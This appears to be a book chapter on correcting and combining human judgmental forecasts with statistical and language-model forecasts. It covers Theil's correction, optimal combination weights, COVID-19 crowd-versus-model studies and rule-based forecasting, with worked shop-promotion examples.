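A forecaster can have no mean bias and no regression bias and still waste information. A forecast is called efficient if it makes the best use of all the relevant information available at the time. One way to test for efficiency is to check whether information the forecaster could have had would have predicted the error.

Robert Fildes used this idea in *Efficient use of information in the formation of subjective industry forecasts* (1991), which studied a panel of experts who forecast construction output up to three years ahead. His method attributes errors to four sources. The experts may give the wrong weight to the economic factors that determine output, misunderstand how those factors work, or forecast them badly. The fourth source is random shocks, which nobody can correct for.

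The correction adds lagged variables to the regression, meaning values from earlier periods. In a simple form:

A = a + b × J + c × X

X might be the previous period's output, or an economic indicator already published when the expert made the forecast. If c is clearly different from zero, the expert has given X too much or too little weight. Suppose a planner overreacts to recent sales, and the regression gives c = −0.2 when X is last week's sales minus their normal level. After a week 30 units above normal, the correction lowers the forecast by 6 units. Theil's regression cannot do this because it applies the same correction to every forecast of 160, whatever happened the week before.

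Fildes found that the construction panel started from its previous forecast and adjusted it, gave too much weight to recently released information, and did not understand the industry's dynamics. The panel was still more accurate than an econometric model, and Fildes concluded that its forecasts could be "de-biased". This is encouraging for correction because the experts evidently had useful knowledge. But each variable added to a correction requires estimating another coefficient, and many firms have too few past forecasts to estimate even two.

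### Too few past forecasts

The slope of the shop's regression depends entirely on the first and fourth promotions, even though the regression fits all the past promotions very well. In the other two, the planner forecast exactly the average of 140, so they don't show how sales vary with the forecast. If the shop had sold 145 units in week 4 instead of 135, the slope would have been 0.75 and the corrected forecast 142.5 instead of 135. The subtraction rule's forecast would have changed less, from 145 to 147.5.

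This is an example of the bias–variance trade-off. A more flexible rule can remove more of the systematic error, but its coefficients depend more on chance variation in the person's record. For Theil's correction, Blanc calculates that if forecasts and outcomes are jointly normal and the biases stay the same, the expected MSE after correction is the random error multiplied by 1 + 1/(n − 3), where n is the number of past forecasts. The correction is worthwhile only if this increase is smaller than the bias it removes.

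Blanc's formula includes only the uncertainty in the slope. A firm must also estimate the intercept, which under the same assumptions multiplies the result by a further factor of 1 + 1/n. The table shows the effect for a fairly good forecaster, whose uncorrected MSE of 110 consists of 100 from random error and only 10 from systematic error.

| Past forecasts | Expected MSE, uncertain slope only | Expected MSE, uncertain slope and intercept |
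|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 180 |
| 8 | 120 | 135 |
| 13 | 110 | 118 |
| 23 | 105 | 110 |

With eight past forecasts, correcting this person's forecasts would make them less accurate on balance. The break-even point is 13 past forecasts by Blanc's formula and about 23 once the intercept is included.

Correction helps sooner when the forecaster is worse. Blanc concludes that 10 to 20 observations are enough in most cases with a substantial bias, but recommends more in practice because real data often contain more extreme values than a normal distribution. For the shop, the formula gives a minimum of only four promotions. This is not very reassuring, because the formula treats the biases calculated from those same four promotions as the true ones.

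A single unusual outcome can also distort a regression, because squaring the errors gives large ones so much influence. Blanc therefore tests least absolute deviation, a more robust method that finds the line with the smallest sum of absolute errors. If a customer unexpectedly cancels a huge order, that month will pull the line much less. The method doesn't protect against unusual forecasts, so a planner who once typed an extra zero could still distort the correction.

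### When the bias changes

All these rules assume that the person's biases are systematic and will persist. Suppose the planner notices the pattern, forecasts 135 for the next promotion, and is exactly right. Subtraction would lower the forecast to 120 and the regression would lower it to 122.5, so the firm would be correcting a mistake that the planner no longer makes.

This complicates using corrections as feedback, an option that Onkal-Atay, Thomson and Pollock mention in *Judgmental Forecasting*. Telling the planner about the average error of 15 may well be useful. But if the planner then forecasts lower, the firm has to stop subtracting 15, and it will take several more promotions to find out how much bias remains.

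A correction can also become outdated when staff change, since the new planner may be cautious where the old one was optimistic. The quantity being forecast can change too. If the shop moves to a busier street, a planner who used to expect too much from promotions may begin to expect too little. Blanc shows that corrections remain useful after larger changes when the forecasts are still heavily biased, because there is more error to remove. If a forecaster is nearly unbiased, correction can improve the forecasts only slightly, and an outdated correction can easily make them worse.

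People may also change their forecasts to offset the correction. A planner who wants the shop to stock 160 units, and knows that the firm will subtract 15, can forecast 175. Under the regression, the planner would have to enter 210. Once these padded forecasts enter the record, the firm will make larger cuts and the planner will have a reason to pad even more. This argument is based on incentives, not experiments, but it fits how people in companies describe forecasting. Fildes and colleagues cite a study of a multinational's product managers in which 92% thought organisational politics influenced their forecasts.

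One remedy is to give recent forecasts more weight in the regression. With a discount factor of 1.1 a month, for example, a forecast from a year ago counts about a third as much as the latest one. Paul Goodwin tested this in *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997), where 100 people extrapolated several kinds of series. Theil's original correction worked best on noisy series but seriously reduced accuracy on some others. The discounted version helped when the underlying pattern changed or became clearer over time, and it never made the forecasts significantly worse.

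Goodwin proposed choosing the discount factor by trying a range of values and keeping the one that would have worked best on the latest 12 observations. Another option, suggested by Blanc, is to test for a sudden break in the relationship between forecasts and outcomes and give less weight to the data before it. Both methods effectively shorten the record, which makes the estimates less reliable.

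Trends cause a different problem. If sales grow steadily and the planner knows it, forecasts and sales will rise together, and the regression slope will be close to 1 even if the planner predicts nothing but the growth well. In an example Blanc constructs, removing the shared trend lowers the slope from 0.99 to 0.00. Blanc suggests that this effect, along with the way people forecast trends, may explain why Theil's correction did badly on some of Goodwin's series.

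### Tests on real forecasts

Onkal-Atay and colleagues noted that there had been little research on statistical correction. The few studies that Blanc reviews have mixed results, but several of the gains are large enough to take seriously.

In the largest of these studies, Elgers and others corrected 6,302 forecasts by financial analysts of companies' yearly earnings, which significantly reduced the MSE. Shaffer studied one expert's 33 quarterly forecasts of a macroeconomic indicator and found that correction reduced the MSE by nearly 25%. Moriarty examined a single sales series over six years. Correction significantly reduced the error in two of the four years with a mean bias, and the other two had much less bias to remove.

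Bohara and others found the opposite with US forecasts of national output, prices and company profits. Correction substantially increased the errors for all four series they tested. This is unsurprising because the forecasts were averages from 50 to 60 forecasters, whose individual biases had probably partly cancelled out, and all four series had clear trends.

According to Blanc, Goodwin found that Theil's method made students' forecasts more accurate, even when the series included occasional promotions. Goodwin also tested the method on up to 42 months of sales data from three companies in different industries. The corrected forecasts were more accurate than the originals at two companies, but the improvement was statistically significant at only one. In *Correct or combine?*, Goodwin (2000) also considered combining the forecasts with statistical ones.

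Companies may care more about cost than accuracy. Goodwin (1996), in *Statistical correction of judgmental point forecasts and decisions*, pointed out that when errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other, a number labelled a "forecast" is really a decision. For example, an ordinary Theil correction at the retailer whose planners raised forecasts to cover high demand would remove their extra stock along with their mistakes, so the correction has to take the costs into account. In Goodwin's company data, correction could have reduced the cost of making too much or too little by 26% to 54%, depending on how much more one cost than the other.

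Blanc's own test used 113,400 cash-flow forecasts from a multinational company based in Germany. Financial managers at 41 subsidiaries had forecast payments in and out, in 27 currencies. Blanc fitted a separate correction to each series and forecast horizon and tested it on the final 12 months. The test was smaller than the number of forecasts suggests, because there were only 175 series of actual payments, each with forecasts at nine horizons, and Blanc filled in missing horizons by repeating the latest available forecast.

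The table shows the median change in MSE compared with the managers' uncorrected forecasts, using equal weights and no allowance for breaks. Negative numbers are improvements. "Differenced" means the regression used changes from the last known value.

| Type of series | Number | Original data | Differenced | Trend removed | Trend and season removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 42 | −24% | −2% | −17% | −3% |
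| Trended | 73 | +1% | −8% | −6% | +2% |
| Seasonal | 15 | +3% | +3% | +3% | +9% |
| Trended and seasonal | 45 | 0% | −7% | −3% | −20% |

Theil's plain correction worked well for stable series but was useless for the rest. With suitable preparation of the data, it also helped with trended series, and helped a good deal when they were also seasonal. For purely seasonal series, correction tended to help when the payments were fairly steady and to do considerable harm when they were volatile. A firm cannot count on gains quite as large as the best number in each row, because it would have to choose how to prepare the data before seeing the results.

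The more elaborate remedies were disappointing. Least absolute deviation made little difference overall. Discounting old forecasts was clearly useful only when Blanc had left a trend in the data. Allowing for breaks increased the errors for all four types of series, probably because the breaks were too hard to identify reliably and the procedure often threw away useful data. Blanc doubts another possible explanation, that the managers' biases were constant over six years.

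The estimated slopes were very low for stable series, so the corrected forecast was mostly the average of past payments. They were also low after trend and season were removed, which suggests that the managers had little skill at predicting departures from the regular pattern. In these cases, correcting the managers' forecasts largely meant replacing them with a simple statistical forecast.

A low slope shrinks both forecasts in the same way, which may be right for an ordinary month but badly wrong for one when a manager knows that a large customer will pay early. Blanc accepts that automatic correction can spoil a forecast based on real knowledge of a coming event, and suggests sending the largest changes back to the forecaster, with an explanation, before anyone uses them.

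## Averaging a person's forecast with the model's

Forecast combination, unlike Theil's standard correction, uses the model's forecast as well as the planner's. It takes a weighted average of S and an independent J, usually with equal weights. For the shop's next promotion, this gives (100 + 160) ÷ 2 = 130 units.

On the four earlier promotions, the averages would have been 110, 120, 120 and 130, against sales of 115, 130, 120 and 135. Their mean absolute error is 5 units, compared with 25 for the model and 15 for the planner.

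The average does so well because sales were between the two forecasts every time, so the errors partly cancelled. Researchers call this bracketing. When the forecasts are both too high or both too low, nothing cancels, and the error of an equal average is halfway between the two errors. The absolute error of an equal average is therefore never larger than the mean of the two forecasts' absolute errors, and it is smaller whenever they bracket the outcome. That makes averaging safer than picking a source at random, but a firm that knows which source is better can sometimes do better by always using that one.

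The shop is an unusually favourable case for averaging. Sales fell between its two forecasts all four times, and the forecasts' biases of −25 and +15 units partly cancelled, so their average was only 5 units too low. Averaging would help much less if both forecasts tended to be too high.

### The best weights

Suppose that J has weight w, S has weight 1 − w, and neither forecast is biased. Let σ_J and σ_S be the standard deviations of the two forecasts' errors, and ρ the correlation between those errors. The variance of the combined forecast's error is:

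w² × σ_J² + (1 − w)² × σ_S² + 2 × w × (1 − w) × ρ × σ_J × σ_S

With equal weights, the first two terms are each a quarter of one source's error variance. The third depends on ρ, the correlation between the two sources' errors. If the forecasts are equally accurate, the error variance of their average is (1 + ρ) ÷ 2 times that of either one. Averaging therefore halves the variance if the errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only a tenth if ρ is 0.8.

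The variance is smallest when:

w = (σ_S² − ρ × σ_J × σ_S) ÷ (σ_J² + σ_S² − 2 × ρ × σ_J × σ_S)

Blanc credits these "optimal weights" to the economists Bates and Granger, who introduced them in 1969, and illustrates them with two forecasts whose error variances are 1 and 4. The table lists some of the results.

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the more accurate forecast | Error variance with the best weights | Error variance with equal weights |
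|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 2.00 |

When the correlation between the two forecasts' errors is 0.5, the less accurate forecast gets a weight of zero. At 0.75 it becomes useful again, but with a weight of −0.25, because it tends to miss in the same direction as the better forecast and by more. The gap between the two therefore suggests which way the better forecast is wrong.

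Equal weights do badly in this example because one forecast is much worse than the other. If the errors are uncorrelated, an equal average beats the better forecast as long as the standard deviation of the worse forecast's errors is less than 1.73 times that of the better one's. The limit falls to 1.30 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.11 at 0.8. A firm whose planner and model make similar mistakes should therefore weight them equally only if they are about equally accurate.

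At the shop, the planner's and the model's errors have the same variance, 62.5, and a correlation of −0.6, so the formula gives the two forecasts equal weights. But it doesn't account for bias, and the model's bias is larger. To minimise the mean squared error, the shop can multiply each past adjustment D by that week's sales minus S, then divide the average of these products by the average of D². This gives the planner a weight of 1,100 ÷ 1,800 = 0.61 and a next forecast of 137. If the shop had sold 145 units in week 4 instead of 135, the weight would have been 0.69 and the forecast 142, while the equal average would still have been 130.

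### Half model, half manager

The best-known case for equal weights is *Database Models and Managerial Intuition: 50% Model + 50% Manager* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990). It covers five business forecasting situations, which Blanc describes as catalogue fashion sales at two companies and coupon redemption rates at three. The combination always beat both the model and the manager. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain, by 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two. This implies that R² rose from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. Five situations are not many, but the gain is large, and Blattberg and Hoch used cross-validation, which tests a model on data not used to fit it.

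Blattberg and Hoch treated equal weighting as a heuristic, not as the mathematically best answer. Its appeal is largely practical, since a firm can start using it immediately without a record of past forecasts, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Managers may also accept it more easily than an estimated formula, because they know their own forecast counts for half of the result. A manager who learns that a regression has given their forecast a weight of 0.13 may stop putting much effort into it.

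Equal weights can also be more accurate than estimated ones when a firm has few past forecasts. Suppose the error variances are 100 and 150 and the errors are uncorrelated. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give an error variance of 60. Equal weights give 62.5, so knowing the best weights would reduce the variance by only 2.5. But the firm has to estimate them. If the errors are jointly normal and average zero, estimating the weight from n past forecasts multiplies the variance of 60 by 1 + 1/(n − 2). With 10 past forecasts, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.17, so chance could easily turn 0.6 into 0.4 or 0.8, and the error variance rises to 67.5, which is worse than equal weights. The firm needs 26 past forecasts to match equal weights.

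When one source is clearly worse, estimated weights outperform equal weights after far fewer past forecasts. With error variances of 100 and 400, equal weights give a combined error variance of 125, while weights estimated from 10 past forecasts give an expected 90. So equal weights are best when the sources are about equally accurate or the record is short, and worst when a long record shows that one source is poor.

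Studies that Blanc reviews fit this reasoning. Bohara and others combined economists' forecasts of four macroeconomic series with a statistical model's. The simple average beat both sources for two of the series. Weights from an unrestricted regression did worse than the simple average for all four, and weights forced to add up to 1 did better than it for only one series. But when Lobo and Nair combined analysts' and statistical forecasts of 96 companies' earnings, weights learned from two years of data beat equal weights. They estimated the weights across companies, which gave them far more data than one company's record would. A retailer with thousands of products could do the same if its planners are similar enough to share a weight.

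Equal weights also fail when the planner has decisive information that the model lacks, and data from ordinary weeks will not reveal this problem. If the planner learns that a product's only customer has closed its plant and forecasts zero, while the model forecasts 100, the average is 50 units that nobody will buy. The planner's private information gets half the weight whether it is a rumour or a certainty. As with a statistical correction, the planner can get round the rule by exaggerating. For example, a planner who wants the shop to stock 160 when the model forecasts 100 can forecast 220.

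### Keeping the two forecasts separate

The variance formula works even if the errors are correlated. But the gain from averaging depends on the errors being different, so the planner should forecast before seeing S.

Suppose the shop shows its planner the model's forecast of 100 first, and the planner moves only half as far from it as they otherwise would. Their forecasts for the four promotions become 110, 120, 120 and 130, with a mean absolute error of 5. If the shop now averages these with the model's 100, it gets 105, 110, 110 and 115, and the error rises to 15. The planner's forecasts were already an average of their own view and the model's, so averaging again reduces the weight on the planner's knowledge to a quarter. The half-weight rule in the four-company study had the same problem.

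Even if a planner can't see the model's forecast, their errors may still be related, because the same unusual month in the sales data can mislead both. Zellner and colleagues cite the view that dependence between people's judgments, caused by shared information and similar educational backgrounds, is one of the biggest challenges in combining them. The same concern applies to a person and a model. They also describe a remedy, which is to have forecasters compete to be the most accurate. Competition gives forecasters an incentive to emphasise what only they know instead of reporting their honest best estimate. This makes each forecast more extreme but the errors less correlated, which can improve the joint forecast. It would be a bad incentive for a planner whose forecast is final and won't be averaged with others.

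Showing one forecaster the other's forecast can reduce the benefit of combining the two. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) measured this effect, although their forecasters were language models, not people. They asked the language models for the probabilities of events that markets, crowds or statistical models had also forecast. When the language models saw the outside forecast first, the improvement available from combining the two fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072 on their squared-error scale.

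### Tests on product sales

Franses and Legerstee (2011), in *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts*, tested combinations on a much larger scale than Blattberg and Hoch. (An SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is an individual product.) They used monthly forecasts from a Dutch-based pharmaceutical company for October 2004 to October 2006. Headquarters sent model forecasts based only on past sales to about 50 experts in 37 countries, who then made their own forecasts up to 12 months ahead. Each country had 10 to 85 products.

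For every country and forecast horizon, Franses and Legerstee tried 21 weights on the model, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and kept the one that gave the smallest forecast error. In 89% of the 444 cases, the best forecast combined the expert's forecast with the model's. The expert alone was best in 5% and the model alone in 6%. The average best weight on the model was between 0.49 and 0.55 at every horizon.

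This is weaker evidence for averaging than it seems. The researchers chose each weight using the same data on which they scored it, so the chosen combination could never do worse than the expert or the model alone. Nineteen of the 21 possible weights mixed the two forecasts, and even an expert who added little would often get some weight by chance. In most cases the error changed only slightly with the weight, so many of the gains may have been small.

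The average weight was about half, but the best weight varied widely between countries. Detailed results in the paper's 2009 version show that, for forecasts one month ahead, the best weight on the model was between 0.4 and 0.6 in only 12 of the 37 countries. It was 0 in two countries and 1 in two others. At short horizons, the weight on the expert was highest for experts aged around 40, while gender, years in the job and the number of products made no clear difference. With only one observation per country, the age finding could easily be a fluke.

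The experts had seen the model's forecast, so giving them half weight amounts to halving their adjustments. This suggests that the experts adjusted in a useful direction on average, but about twice as far as they should have. Franses and Legerstee (2010) reached a similar conclusion in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, using data from what appears to be the same company. The experts' forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse, because the experts put too much weight on their own contribution.

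Actual sales fell between the two forecasts in only about 27% of cases, compared with the 50% one would expect from unbiased forecasts with unrelated errors. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, 27% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.66 between them. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts would then reduce the error variance by 17% and the typical error by only 9%. At horizons of one to five months and of 11 and 12 months, the best weight was closer to one half in countries where sales fell between the forecasts more often, as theory predicts. This pattern did not appear at horizons of six to ten months.

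Older tests in which people may have been less influenced by the model are also fairly positive. In Blanc's account, Sanders and Ritzman found that statistical models forecast 22 daily demand series better than warehouse planners did, but that combining the two was better still. In a later experiment, combinations that included forecasts from warehouse managers, who knew the business, beat those that included forecasts from students trained in forecasting methods. Goodwin similarly found that averaging the model's forecasts with students' improved on the model only in special periods, when the students had extra information, whereas averaging them with real forecasts at two companies beat any individual source.

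These findings support the usual reason for including people, which is that they have information the model lacks. Franses disagreed in a 2011 analysis that split expert forecasts into a part that a model could reproduce and a remainder, the expert's intuition. The combination's success came mainly from the reproducible part, while the intuition mattered less and partly averaged out. If that is generally true, some firms could get much of the benefit by averaging two different models.

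### Epidemics

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many modelling teams published weekly forecasts of the same quantities, which gave researchers an unusual chance to test averages. In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) ran monthly surveys in the United States from January to June 2021. They collected forecasts of weekly cases and deaths from 68 members of the forecasting site Metaculus and 323 members of Good Judgment Open, and combined them with forecasts from 46 computational models. They scored each forecast with the weighted interval score, which extends the absolute error to forecasts that give a range of possible values, so lower scores are better.

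Adding people's forecasts to the combined models improved the forecasts of cases but did not clearly improve those of deaths. Individual people were less accurate than individual models on average, but the combined human forecast was about as good as the combined model forecast.

The improvement for cases seems to have come from the central human forecast being closer to the outcome more often than the central model forecast. Their errors could not cancel, because in all six surveys both forecasts were too high or both were too low. Six surveys, all taken while cases and deaths were generally falling, cannot show whether this would happen again.

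McAndrew and colleagues also compared equal weights with weights based on past performance. The two were often about equally good for cases, but for deaths the result depended on how the researchers filled in missing forecasts. These gaps were a serious practical problem. At the deadline, 71% of forecasts were missing for the average person and 34% for the average model. A firm that asks planners for a separate forecast of every product should expect gaps too.

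The same split between cases and deaths appeared in Europe. For *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues collected forecasts from 32 researchers and volunteers over 21 weeks, though typically only six people contributed to each forecast. Two weeks ahead, the crowd scored 11% better than the combined models for cases and 26% worse for deaths. Adding the crowd to the combination improved case forecasts at every horizon but mostly worsened death forecasts. The combination used the median of the submitted forecasts, which limits the influence of any one of them.

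Bosse and colleagues suggest that people are relatively good at foreseeing trends that are hard to model. Germany announced a partial lockdown in early November 2020, and the human forecasters were the quickest to adapt when cases stopped rising. Deaths follow cases after a delay that a model can calculate but people find hard to judge by eye. In this study, people contributed more when news affected the outcome than when the outcome could be predicted from existing data.

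Even a weak source can be worth adding. One of the team's models was 22% worse than the combined models at forecasting deaths two weeks ahead, yet including it would have improved the median at every horizon. It would have made a mean slightly worse at most horizons, probably because it pointed in the right direction but overshot.

### Averaging people with language models

Language models can forecast events that have no long series of past data, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month. The forecasts are usually probabilities, and researchers score them with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Because the Brier score is a squared error, the variance argument applies here too.

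A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so it is worth averaging several of its forecasts. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that averaging independent forecasts from their system did much better than using just one. The gains diminished after a handful, and they settled on ten per question. Averaging reduces the random variation between the model's answers but not the mistakes they share, so a person's forecast has to help correct those.

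Tiwari and colleagues combined language models' forecasts with outside forecasts on 4,974 questions with known answers. About nine in ten of the outside forecasts came from prediction markets or forecasting crowds, and the rest from statistical models. The best language model had a Brier score of 0.095, against 0.076 for the outside forecasts after calibration (lower is better). Although the language models were clearly worse, adding their forecasts improved the outside forecasts by 3.35% when the researchers used earlier questions to learn a separate weight for each source.

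The gain was greatest on questions with few participants. The language models' total weight averaged 0.20 for the quarter of questions with the least participation and 0.03 for the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. In a later check on 1,173 new questions, the overall gain was similar, but that result was also compatible with no gain.

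Adding people's forecasts to the language models' helped much more than the reverse. The best combination of language models alone scored 0.087, and adding the outside forecasts lowered this to 0.073, an improvement of 16%. However, the language models were bound to need help, because they were fairly small open ones, well behind the strongest of 2026, and could not search for news.

*ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark published in November, tested fixed weights instead. It blended the average forecast of four language models with the market price.

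| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of four language models | 0.219 |
| Half models, half market | 0.189 |
| One fifth models, four fifths market | 0.179 |
| Market alone | 0.176 |

An equal blend of the language models' and the market's forecasts was much more accurate than the models alone but slightly less accurate than the market alone. Giving the models a smaller weight would still have been worse than using the market alone. The Brier score of a blend is a quadratic function of the weight, so the scores for the models, the market and the equal blend determine the whole curve, and the score worsens as soon as the models get any positive weight.

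This is less encouraging than earlier research by Halawi and others, which *ForecastGym* cites as showing that a weighted average of a language model's forecast and a crowd's can beat both. Tiwari and colleagues also list the AIA Forecaster among the hybrid systems whose developers reported improvements over the individual sources. How much the crowd's forecast improves probably depends on how accurate the crowd already is.

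In both 2026 tests, people still improved the average by a wide margin. Neither test measured how their contribution changed from one generation of models to the next, so it is unclear whether it is shrinking, or how quickly. The human forecasts usually came from a market or a crowd, which had already averaged away many individual mistakes, and some of its members may have consulted language models themselves. A single planner has neither advantage, so giving the planner's forecast half the weight is justified only if it is nearly as accurate as the model's or its errors are quite different.

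## Using judgment as an input to the model

An average takes in the planner's whole forecast, including guesses about trend and season that the model can usually make better. A firm can instead ask the planner for one ingredient and let the model calculate the forecast. The ingredient may be:

- the size of a coming event
- a variable that matters, or a rule for handling the data
- a choice among candidate models
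- a value for one of the model's parameters, or a prior belief about it.

In the promotion example, suppose the planner estimates that the next promotion will add 60 units. If the model adds all 60 to its forecast of 100, the result is 160, the same as when the planner adjusts the forecast by hand. But this time the planner estimates only the effect of the promotion, without seeing the model's forecast S, and so cannot stay too close to S or change it because last week's forecast was wrong.

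*Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1998) reviewed 47 studies and concluded that judgment works best as an input to a statistical method, less well as a separate forecast, and worst as a revision of the model's forecast. The studies were too few and too poorly described for a statistical summary, and Armstrong and Collopy had developed one of the input methods themselves. Later evidence is mixed, and judgment as an input did poorly in a laboratory experiment by Brau and colleagues (2023).

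### The size of a coming event

The procedure is short, but it is easy to skip the first two steps:

1. Find out which events the model already allows for.
2. Remove the effects of past events from the sales history, so that S describes an ordinary week.
3. Ask how much the event will change sales compared with the same week without it, and do not show S.
4. If the event may not happen, multiply the answer by its probability.
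5. Add the result to S.

Skipping step 1 leads to double counting. If the shop runs a promotion every December, a seasonal model will already predict high December sales, and adding the planner's +60 will count the promotion twice. A planner who never sees S can't notice that it already looks high, as someone adjusting it by hand might.

The question should also specify a unit. A planner who has an ordinary week of 100 in mind may mean 60 units or 60%. If S is 150 because of the season, adding 60 units gives a forecast of 210, while adding 60% gives 240.

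Most importantly, adding the planner's estimate in full assumes that the estimates are right on average and that when one is 20 units higher than another, the event actually adds about 20 units more. Neither is true at the shop, because the planner overestimates both the average effect of promotions and the differences between them. If the next promotion adds 35 units, the shop will have 25 too many. This simple version passes every error into the forecast, but a firm with enough records can instead estimate how much weight to give the planner's estimates.

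### Asking for the adjustment instead of the forecast

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) argues that a firm that wants the planner's private information should usually ask for a "private information adjustment", rather than ask for J and have the algorithm extract the information from it. The adjustment is how much the planner thinks the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that only the planner has.

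The argument for asking people for an adjustment rather than a direct forecast depends on random error. Someone who looks at the same sales chart on two days may well give two different forecasts. A direct forecast contains this error as well as any error in judging the private information. An adjustment avoids the error in reading the chart because the person doesn't have to turn the public data into a number.

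Three variances are enough to show how this works. Let q be the variance of the private information's true effect, u the variance of the person's random error in using the public data, and v the variance of the random error in using the private information. Assume that all three are independent and average zero. The algorithm can subtract S from a direct forecast, which leaves the true effect plus both errors. An adjustment is the true effect plus only the second error. If the algorithm gives each answer the best possible weight, the variance it still cannot explain is:

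- with a direct forecast: q × (u + v) ÷ (q + u + v)
- with an adjustment: q × v ÷ (q + v)

The table uses a private effect with a standard deviation of 20 units, so q is 400. That is also the error variance if the algorithm ignores the person.

| Typical error in using public data (units) | Typical error in using private information (units) | Error variance, direct forecast | Error variance, adjustment | Gap |
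|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 15 | 10 | 179 | 80 | 99 |
| 30 | 10 | 286 | 80 | 206 |
| 15 | 30 | 295 | 277 | 18 |

These figures match what Ibrahim and colleagues prove with their own models. For a perfectly consistent person, the two questions are equally good, because the algorithm can find the adjustment by subtraction. The advantage of asking for the adjustment grows as people use the public data more erratically, and shrinks as they use their private information more erratically. Controlled experiments with students and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supported these predictions.

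A firm should therefore gain most from changing the question when the sales history is hard to interpret but the event is fairly easy to judge. If nobody can guess a promotion's effect to within 30 units, changing the question will achieve little, and it may even be better not to ask. In the last row, adding the full adjustment would give an error variance of 900, more than twice the 400 from ignoring the person. The algorithm achieves 277 only by giving the adjustment a weight of about 0.3.

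The question also requires people to know which of their information the algorithm doesn't use. Researchers can arrange this in an experiment by choosing the algorithm's inputs. But a planner may not know whether the software accounts for next month's price cut, and will then find a question about "information the algorithm doesn't use" harder to answer than a request for a forecast.

Armstrong and Collopy (1998) similarly recommended that experts decide on adjustments before seeing the forecast, though they knew of no tests of the idea. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) gives one reason to hide the forecast. It hypothesises that people who see an algorithm's prediction tend to average it with their own, using the same weight whether or not they know anything useful. They would therefore give too little weight to important news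 and too much to an ordinary hunch.

Some organisations have only direct forecasts on file. At the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam, planners scheduled operations mainly from surgeons' estimates of how long each operation would take. *Can statisticians beat surgeons at the planning of operations?* (2013) found that statistical models often predicted the length better, but noted that the surgeons' estimates could still contain valuable information. The hospital could add those estimates to the model as a variable.

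A firm can check whether its planner has information that the algorithm lacks by looking at cases the algorithm cannot distinguish. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses human judgment to distinguish between these cases. The shop's model could not distinguish between its four promotions, but the planner seemed to know which would be bigger. Four promotions prove very little, but if this continued, the planner would clearly have information that the model lacked.

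### Variables and rules

In econometric forecasting, according to Armstrong and Collopy, a person usually chooses the variables and says in which direction each should affect the outcome, and a regression estimates how large the effects are. At the shop, the planner might choose the depth of the discount as a variable and expect deeper discounts to raise sales. The planner's tendency to exaggerate promotions then does no harm, because the regression estimates how many extra units a discount will sell.

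This works only if the shop has enough past discounts to estimate their effect and knows the variable's future value. The shop sets its own discounts, but it would have to forecast a competitor's. Armstrong and Collopy advise against stepwise regression, in which software chooses the variables by searching the data, because it doesn't use what people know about the subject.

*Rule-based forecasting* uses judgment more extensively. It combines the forecasts of several simple methods, using written rules to decide how much weight each method gets. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, explain that the judgment comes from two sources. Forecasting experts supply the rules, and people who know the subject describe the series to be forecast. In the original version, the steps are:

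1. An analyst describes the series with 18 features, such as whether the recent trend is unstable or the last observation unusual.
2. One of these features is the "causal forces", the overall direction in which outside factors are pushing the series. They may favour growth, decay or a return to the average, for example, or be unknown.
3. Rules use the features to weight four methods: repeating the last value, fitting a straight line, and two versions of exponential smoothing, which gives recent data more weight than old data.
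4. Other rules reduce the long-range trend, especially if it contradicts the causal forces. With 5% damping, the trend counts for 95% in the second year, about 90% in the third, and so on.
5. The system blends a short-range and a long-range forecast, relying more on the long-range one for later years.

General Motors' sales fell in 1970, the last year of the data used by Collopy and Armstrong (1992) in *Rule-Based Forecasting*. They guessed that something unusual had happened, and learned that a strike had cost the company 20% of its annual sales. They used this knowledge to adjust the 1970 figure and marked it as unusual, so the system did not treat the fall as the start of a decline.

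Armstrong and Collopy take another example from a famous 1980 bet between the economist Julian Simon and the ecologist Paul Ehrlich. Simon bet that the prices of natural resources would not rise in real terms, and Ehrlich chose five metals. The price of chromium, one of the five, had been rising, so ordinary smoothing predicted sharply higher prices by 1990. When the analysts specified "decay" as the causal force, because mining and recycling keep improving, the system predicted a small rise followed by a fall. Simon won on all five metals. The example illustrates the method well, but it is poor evidence because the analysts chose it after they knew the result.

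### How well the rules worked

The main test is much better evidence than the bet. Collopy and Armstrong wrote 99 rules based on published research, a survey of 49 forecasters and recordings of five experts, including Armstrong. The experts described their reasoning as they forecast six series. Collopy and Armstrong tuned the rules on 36 annual economic and demographic series, then tested them on 90 others in three batches, retuning after each of the first two.

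Rule-based forecasting had a median percentage error 13% lower than an equal average of standard statistical methods for forecasts one year ahead, and 42% lower for forecasts six years ahead. In the last batch, however, it was less accurate than the equal average when judged by MAPE, which a few large errors can dominate.

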